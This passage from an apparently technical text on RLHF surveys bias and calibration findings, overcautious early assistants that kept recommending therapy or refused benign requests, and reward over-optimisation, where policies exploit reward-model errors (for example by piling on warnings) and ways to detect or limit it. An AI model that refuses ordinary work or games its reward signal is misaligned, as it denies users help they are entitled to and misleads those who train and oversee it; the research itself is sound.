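InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests made of paired sentences, where one sentence might describe a male nurse and the other a female nurse. The researchers used entropy to measure how evenly a model splits its probability between the two sentences, and counted a less even split as more bias. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% has 0.47 bits. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its entropy. But a model that favours the stereotype 90% of the time gets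 the same score as one that favours its opposite 90% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the direction of the bias, and concluded that InstructGPT was just more certain of its choices when asked to be respectful.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar using a different measure. RLHF made their model's text about every racial and religious group more positive but did not remove the differences between groups.

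### False premises and hedging

OpenAI illustrated InstructGPT's mistakes with prompts including "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" GPT-3 generated a mock dialogue about socks and enlightenment. InstructGPT generated an answer in the tone of a helpful expert, without pointing out that people do not eat socks. The answer mentioned many theories, including one that a sock helps the brain return from its altered state, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them.

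Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. An answer that accepts a false premise may be more misleading than GPT-3's answer, because it looks like a serious reply.

InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers attribute this partly to their instructions to labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. Labellers may have come to favour hedged answers in general, and the reward model would then have learned to favour them too.

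The model had trouble with requests that combined several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also usually followed harmful instructions. The researchers had chosen to allow this because the same output can be harmful in one setting and useful in another, for example as training data for a toxicity filter.

### Anthropic's assistant and the cost of caution

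Bai and colleagues tried to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and let crowdworkers decide what the two words meant. To collect comparisons for helpfulness, they had the workers ask for assistance and pick the better of two replies at each turn, so the conversation tended to improve as it went on. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the conversation got worse.

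The second method finds many kinds of bad behaviour, but it gives few examples of handling a difficult conversation well. Bai and colleagues believe this mismatch caused problems in reinforcement learning. Some early policies over-learned harmlessness and kept recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed only mild unhappiness. Such a reply is easy to learn because the policy only has to recognise that a topic is sensitive, without working out how to help with the user's actual problem.

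Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data reduced the conflict between the two goals. A policy trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful replies, while the policy trained on both was much less harmful and still very helpful. Crowdworkers clearly preferred policies that Anthropic updated weekly with fresh comparisons. Controlled experiments with the same amount of data supported this result, so the improvement did not come only from having more comparisons.

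The researchers then hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies over the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks. The test also didn't include attempts to make the model fail.

### Llama 2-Chat and its two reward models

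Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in training its chat models, to handle the conflict between the two. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that labellers compared answers for one quality at a time, under separate guidelines, and produced over 1.4 million comparisons. Each reward model did best on its own kind of data. The helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of held-out helpfulness choices, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On safety choices, the safety model predicted 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

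These accuracies are low because many of the pairs were close in quality. When labellers called one answer "significantly better", the helpfulness model matched their choice on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs, and the safety model on 94.3% of safety pairs. When labellers could barely tell the answers apart, both models matched their choice about 55% of the time.

During PPO, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to lead to unsafe content or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. An answer to an untagged prompt with a safety score of 0.60 therefore gained nothing from being safer. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the tags were an important second check.

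Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. The first four used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers. For the fifth, Meta ran PPO after rejection sampling.

Both steps started from a good SFT model. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations, then compared 180 of them with the SFT model's answers, which were often just as good. The team concluded that labellers' time was better spent comparing model answers than writing demonstrations.

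People compared the final Llama 2-Chat models with other models on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. Against the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The 34-billion-parameter model beat open models of similar size more than 75% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge and a different set of prompts, the final Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, a clearer win than in the human ratings. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PPO.

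The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Its developers had trained it only on samples from the second version, and adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem. The early RLHF models also stopped following standing instructions after a few turns. For example, a user who told the model to reply only in French might later get replies in English.

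To make its model keep following an instruction given in the first message, Meta generated conversations in which every user message repeated the instruction. It then removed the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the result. Afterwards the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns, including kinds it had not seen in this training, such as always answering in haiku.

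### Rewarding refusals and answers separately

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes another way to avoid excessive caution. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward during RLHF. A GPT-4 classifier used a rubric to sort each answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the policy for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe.

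The final GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The two models differed in pretraining as well as safety training, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the classifier alone.

### Measuring instruction following

These human evaluations are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they compared are far behind current ones. The prompts in the *Llama 2* evaluation also included no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters judged only the last reply of each conversation, not how useful the whole conversation was. Raters often disagreed, especially when the models were similar in quality.

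Later benchmarks reduce the need for judgement by using instructions that a program can check. IFEval's (2023) instructions include writing a minimum number of words or using a particular keyword. Developers can train on such constraints, so IFBench (2025) tests whether the skill carries over to new ones. MultiChallenge (2025) tests models in conversations of several turns, including whether they still follow an instruction given at the beginning.

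Such tests measure only part of what InstructGPT's labellers judged. An answer about removing candle wax from a tablecloth can have exactly 100 words, as requested, and still give bad advice. But RewardBench 2 showed that learned reward models are weak at judging whether answers meet precise constraints, so a program that counts words can supply a more reliable reward for this part of the task.

### Confidence after training

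RLHF can also make a language model's probabilities less calibrated. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

One likely cause of the model's overconfidence is that reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing the answer most likely to be correct, rather than for matching the true frequencies as pretraining does. Suppose the pretrained model correctly gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3 on a certain type of question. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, choosing A earns 0.7 on average and choosing B earns 0.3. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55, and chooses A 99% of the time,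 although A is still correct only 70% of the time.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes the same pattern, in which RLHF shifts a model's probabilities towards the answers that were already more likely. This loss of calibration matters most to developers who use the probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. It does not by itself show that the model's written statements of confidence are worse.

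### Variety and generalisation

The same shift reduces variety in longer answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF using PPO. For each of 500 Reddit posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each model and measured how much the summaries differed. These are the results for their largest models in one set of experiments, with 6.7 billion parameters:

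| Measure of variety among summaries of the same post | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, adjusted for length | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Difference in meaning, from sentence embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, on the first measure, so the RLHF model was writing nearly the same summary every time. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not make summaries of different posts more alike, which suggests that reinforcement learning was responsible for that change, not just the reward model's scoring.

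Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty by raising β made summaries worse and less varied. In theory, a higher β should help preserve variety, since it moves the optimal policy closer to the SFT model. They do not explain the result, but a PPO run may not reach the optimum. The finding is a reason not to rely on β alone to preserve variety.

It is less clear how far this loss extends beyond summaries. The same researchers saw no meaningful difference in their first tests on instruction following, perhaps because their measures work best on short texts. *Llama 2* provides indirect evidence from chat models. When Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers to a prompt and kept the best, the RLHF model did best at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, as we would expect if training had made the model's probabilities too concentrated.

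*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token probabilities from variety in finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. For example, a model might split its probability between words such as "warm" and "gentle" at every step, yet recommend using an iron every time it answers the same question.

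Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models gave less varied outputs than their SFT models but performed better on unfamiliar tasks. They tested models with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs. In instruction following, RLHF beat SFT on prompts like those in the training data and on two other sets. Its advantage was largest on the hardest set, where each prompt contained several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and then discussing its significance.

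The evidence from summarisation is weaker. On news articles, which were absent from the RLHF model's training data, GPT-4 preferred that model's summaries to human-written ones 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the SFT model's. But when people judged a sample of 25 articles, they preferred each model's summaries to the human-written ones 30% of the time. The sample is small, but it doesn't support GPT-4's preference for RLHF over SFT on news articles.

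*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how much worse a policy can do on new data than on its training data. The bound is proportional to one over the square root of the number of training examples, so quadrupling the data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that the data cover the important ones. Bounds of this type normally apply to new examples from the same source, so they do not explain success on a different kind of task.

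### Whether RLHF adds abilities

OpenAI's suggestion that RLHF mostly "unlocks" existing abilities assumes that the pretrained model can already produce good answers and that the training is too brief to teach much that is new. GPT-4's exam results support the first assumption. On the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exams, it averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used little compute compared with pretraining, which supports the second assumption.

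The average hides large changes in both directions:

| Exam, multiple-choice questions only | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Some of this is noise, because many of the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics contest, the rise from 20% to 32% is three more correct answers. The design also favours the unlocking view. The prompts contained worked examples, which show a pretrained model what to do, and the comparison left out free-response questions because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage.

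In Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic, RLHF improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on standard benchmarks when the prompt contained no examples, and did not change their scores when it did. RLHF and examples in the prompt seem to have brought out the same ability. Smaller models got worse on many of these tests after RLHF.

InstructGPT also followed instructions on some tasks that were rare in its training data, which was more than 96% English and contained very little code. When given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time and otherwise did things like turning it into a multiple-choice quiz. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did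 not measure how common it was. They also report that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

Other results are harder to explain as unlocking alone. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI saw large gains only after RLHF, even though it had also tried putting examples in the prompt. But OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from the test. The gains would also fit the unlocking view if GPT-4 had already learned both the truth and the popular misconception, and RLHF taught it which one people wanted.

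Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. It has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in that many attempts, so in one sense it already has the ability. If training raises its success rate to 50% per attempt, the ability will seem new to a user who asks once. A fair test would give the original model many attempts and check whether the trained model solves problems that the original never does.

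The formula for the optimal policy only reweights answers that the reference model could already give, which seems to favour the unlocking view. But the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on easier problems could teach the model to solve one that it had almost no chance of solving before. If a solution has ten steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would write the full solution once in ten billion attempts, and training on that problem alone would almost never find anything to reward. If easier problems taught the model to get each step right 90% of the time, it would solve the hard problem in 35% of attempts.

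This is more likely to happen in long training on problems with checkable answers than in a short run on labellers' preferences. It is one reason to share Lambert's doubt that the unlocking view applies to the newest models. PPO's large gains on competition mathematics are consistent with either view, because they measure success within a few attempts rather than what the starting model could solve given many.

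RLHF can weaken abilities as well as bring them out. Before OpenAI added pretraining updates, RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on reading and translation tests. Experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal suggest that SFT would usually cause larger losses. Llama 2-Chat's trouble with rhyme is consistent with this, since it arose while Meta was fine-tuning on selected samples, before it introduced PPO.

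## Over-optimisation: when the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model only estimates how labellers would judge an answer, and PPO trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of those answers are good, but others score highly because the reward model is wrong about them, and these become more common as training continues. Over-optimisation occurs when training exploits these errors so much that the scores keep rising while labellers like the answers less.

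Suppose labellers comparing cleaning advice usually preferred answers with a safety warning, so the reward model learned to give extra points for warnings. PPO first trains the language model to add a warning about scorching the tablecloth, which people like. Further training adds warnings about hot wax, electrical cords and pets, until the advice itself is hard to find. The score can rise at every step because the labellers never compared answers with one warning to answers with many.

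This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

### The first measurements

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, using PPO with different strengths of KL penalty. They then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Policies that had moved slightly from the SFT model wrote better summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preferences fell short of what the reward model predicted and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences. One of the most heavily optimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model.

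Over-optimisation also happens with targets other than learned reward models. The same researchers used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, a standard metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

Anthropic's researchers looked for over-optimisation without collecting more labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then used one model to train a policy and the other to check it, much as a held-out test set reveals overfitting. At first both models gave the policy similar scores. Later the model used in training scored it higher than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors peculiar to that model. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The test can't detect errors that both models share. When crowdworkers compared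 snapshots of a policy directly, their preferences also differed from the reward model's predictions.

The policy can also be over-optimised for one quality and not another. An early Anthropic policy, which kept recommending therapy, scored at the very top of the range in the comparison data for harmlessness but still well within the range for helpfulness.

### Reward and the square root of KL

The Anthropic team also found that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their explanation is that for small changes to a policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with the square of that size.

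For example, suppose a model gives two answers equally often and one of them scores a point higher. Moving 5 percentage points of probability to the better answer raises the average reward by 0.05 and produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the original model. Moving 10 points doubles the reward gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to 0.020 nats.

This line describes the reward model's score, so it can continue long after the answers have started to get worse.

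### Curves for the rise and fall

Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use to train the policy. The PPO runs had no KL penalty except in one experiment that tested its effect.

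Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains disappear. Each method has its own values of α and β. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. On the scale used, the initial policy has a score of zero and the gold scores have a variance of 1.

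The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero. This happens at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is β times d. The paper plots the coefficients without printing them, so take α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 as an illustration. The peak is then at d = e², or 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
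| 4 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.01 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at 25 or 100 nats instead of 55 would lose little, but by 400 nats the policy would be no better than it was at the start. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the result at n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

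*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### What delays the decline

Larger proxy reward models delayed the peak and raised it. In the PPO runs, α stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. Small changes in β shift the peak a lot because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.09 moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises it from 0.74 to 0.93.

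More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeated passes over the same data did not help. A reward model with no information has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and clearly improved the gold score.

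The researchers tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and were surprised that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them, so developers can't assume that a KL limit that is safe for one method is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak.

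### How errors turn into bad answers

One riddle from these experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the experiments measure only how far the proxy departs from it, not how far it departs from human judgement.

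Gao and colleagues distinguish two main ways in which a proxy fails. The milder one is random error. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing a high-scoring answer selects partly for quality and partly for noise. For example, if quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 2 points better on average. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still predicts a better answer, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline.

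The decline happens only if the reward model has learned a pattern that holds in its training data but fails outside it. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that labellers saw, and the reward model then keeps giving higher scores for length well beyond that range. Gao and colleagues think failures like this account for most of the β term. They did not expect that their policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

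### The argument for the KL penalty

The usual case for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy where the reward model works. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The reward model is accurate on answers like the ones labellers compared.
2. The reference model writes answers like those.
3. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model mostly writes the same kind of answer.
4. The reward model's average error on the policy's answers is therefore small, and a higher score means better answers.
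5. The penalty keeps the divergence small enough for this while leaving room to improve.

The first two premises are reasonable at the start of a run if labellers compared the reference model's answers on similar prompts. The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is weaker because it assumes that a policy's unusual answers can't affect its average score much if they are rare.

Tang and colleagues' limit on reward-model error shows why KL is the wrong measure for this step. The limit depends on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. Suppose a policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise gives one answer that the reference model would write once in a trillion attempts. Its KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, yet the limit is 10,000 times the reward model's error on its training data. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as Tang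 and colleagues assume, the harm is tiny because the strange answer appears only 1% of the time, but reward models in RLHF usually have no upper limit on their scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When scores have no upper limit, the size of the rarest errors matters a great deal. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the chance that an error pushes an answer's score above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000 because of an error. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original policy.

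The policy can get the same gain while diverging even less from the reference model. Answers that score above a million have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. If the policy writes them once in 100,000 attempts, it again gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The theorem's proof repeats this step indefinitely, so the divergence approaches zero while the gain stays at 10 or more. The same argument works for larger gains. The policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time, so its real quality hardly changes.

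This fails if the tail is light. If the chance of a score above t is $e^{-t}$, reaching 1,000 points 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and so does reaching a million points once in 100,000 attempts. Extreme answers are so rare that making them common requires too much divergence. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's real quality grow without limit.

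The theorem proves that such policies exist, but PPO may not find them, because it learns from answers it has sampled and would rarely sample a one-in-a-trillion answer. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training on the penalised reward would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They add that bounding the reward rules the problem out, but can distort the goal when the true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading stocks.

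A second reply is that real reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. The researchers scored 16,000 texts from a Llama 2 chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was very improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence from the original model by 13 nats and its average score by about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, so a heavy tail remains possible.

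These tests leave over-optimisation unexplained, because the positive result implies that it should not happen if errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but nearly all the highest-scoring answers will be mediocre. The KL penalty does not separate these answers from excellent ones with the same score and the same probability under the reference model.

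### A penalty that works like stopping early

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, but its answers were no better than those from an unpenalised run at the same distance. The penalty therefore affected quality in much the same way as stopping the unpenalised run early.

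The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, but the extra reward didn't correspond to better answers.

Despite this result, there are reasons to keep the penalty. Gao and colleagues saw signs that the result was especially sensitive to PPO's settings. A penalty also stops optimisation early automatically, which helps if it happens at the right point. This may be why InstructGPT's labellers preferred policies trained with a small penalty to those trained with none. The penalty has other uses too, such as keeping text fluent. But the result does mean that developers need some independent evidence of where quality peaks to choose the penalty's strength well.

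Errors in the reward model distort the optimal policy much more when the penalty is weak. In the formula for that policy, overrating an answer by 0.5 points multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β), which is 1.6 when the penalty coefficient β is 1, 148 when it is 0.1 and about 70 billion when it is 0.02. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the harm from an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, and uses the analysis to argue for combining several reward models.

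### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If they make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them will get ordinary scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining five scores. They took the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows invented scores for a good answer and for one that exploits an error in a single model:

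| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Exploiting answer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | −0.13 |

The average still favours the exploiting answer, while the two cautious rules favour the good one.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and the gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, the final gold score was higher for ensembles than for the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules did not lead to over-optimisation even with 12,500 samples per prompt, but the simple average did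 when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to the ensemble prevented it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. The ensemble's benefits added to those of larger reward models and more data.

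The five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random initial weights of their output layer and the order of the data. Combining their scores protects against accidental errors, but if labellers generally favoured long answers, all five models would learn to favour them and no rule for combining the scores would help.

Running five reward models also takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses a single network with three output layers. In PPO runs with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, training against this network reached about the same gold score as training against three separate models, and both did better than training against a single model.

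### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Another approach is to aim for a set level of reward instead of the maximum. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards made of several parts. They found the level of each part beyond which answers got worse, and this level differed from part to part. They then trained the policy to reach those levels exactly while staying as close as possible to its starting model.

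The method gives each part of the reward a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while that part is below its target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, so the policy loses reward for overshooting. In ordinary RLHF with several rewards, developers fix the weights in advance, and weights that work well for a short run may work badly for a long one.

The best-performing version beat standard PPO and remained more stable when trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Because the two rewards were correlated, their targets depended on each other, and finding them together worked better than finding them separately.

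The test was small. The researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards that measured similarity to the actual next line. They used an average of other automatic metrics in place of human judgement. The method also needs some access to the true measure to find the targets. The researchers reduced this need by searching for the targets during a single run, but for a chat assistant someone would still have to pause training and collect human judgements.

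### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have labellers compare the current policy's answers. If the policy now adds nine warnings to every answer, labellers will reject some of these answers, and a reward model trained on the new comparisons will stop rewarding such answers.

Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons while PPO was running. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches, alternating between labelling and retraining on everything collected so far. Anthropic also worked in batches, with weekly updates. Each new policy wrote better answers than the last, so its comparisons filled a gap in the data at the high end of the score range. These comparisons were harder to predict, and the final reward model was right on 67% of held-out comparisons from the updated policies, compared with 74% of those from the original model. Anthropic collected comparisons from several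 versions of the policy at once because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the gain from repeatedly updating the reward model. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than after a single run of the same length. In the earlier example, a single run to d = 20 ends at 0.01. Four stages of length 5 gain 0.70 each, for a total of 2.8, because each stage uses only the steep early part of the curve. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

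Later experiments found smaller gains. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. After four rounds, each starting from the SFT model, the score stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

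Two choices made a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, and restarting the policy from the SFT model in each round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the faults they had learned. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. This is a problem for the simple calculation above, which assumes that each round builds on the last. Restarting avoids carrying over these faults but gives up the previous policy's progress.

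*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to imitate an expert model's scores and updated it regularly as the policy changed. Each update brought the reward model back into line with the expert, but the policy always over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

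### Detecting the turning point

The most reliable way to decide when to stop training is to pause and collect human ratings. Checking against a second reward model trained on separate data, as in Anthropic's test, is cheaper but misses errors that both reward models share. For the final system, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluation with human ratings that played no part in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

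Average scores can also hide early over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores after putting both on the same scale. The distributions became more alike early in training, then less alike at high KL divergence. This happened in every round, including later ones in which the averages stayed close. The comparison requires a gold model, so it is more useful for research than for monitoring a real run.

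Other work looks for signs of over-optimisation inside the networks. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, and computes a warning indicator from the compressed representation that remains. Miao, Zhang and colleagues examine the policy instead in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025). At each token, they add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the network's final layer and subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it. They call the difference "energy loss". If (3, −1, 2) goes in and (2, −1, 1) comes out, the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2. It rose gradually during PPO in all the models they tested, and rose much further in answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model, for instance through repetition or excessive caution.

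Miao and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward for any change in energy loss relative to the SFT model. With Llama 3 8B on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from PPO with a KL penalty in 51% of comparisons, preferred the KL-penalty answers in 20%, and judged the rest ties. Against an ensemble that used the lowest score, the energy-loss penalty won 45% of comparisons and lost 23%. GPT-4 both identified the exploiting answers and judged most of the comparisons, although the researchers also checked the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with people. Penalising changes in energy loss may also make them less useful as a warning, because a policy could learn to exploit the reward model without changing its energy loss.

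Predicting a reward model's robustness before training begins would be better still. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* suggests checking whether the reward model's scores correlate with the expert's on the policy's answers. Under simplifying assumptions, a positive correlation means that training on the reward model will also raise the expert's score, but only while the policy's answers resemble those checked. The scores from Stiennon and colleagues' reward model agreed with people's judgements at first, and became anti-correlated with them only after the policy had changed.

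## When the human ratings themselves reward the wrong thing

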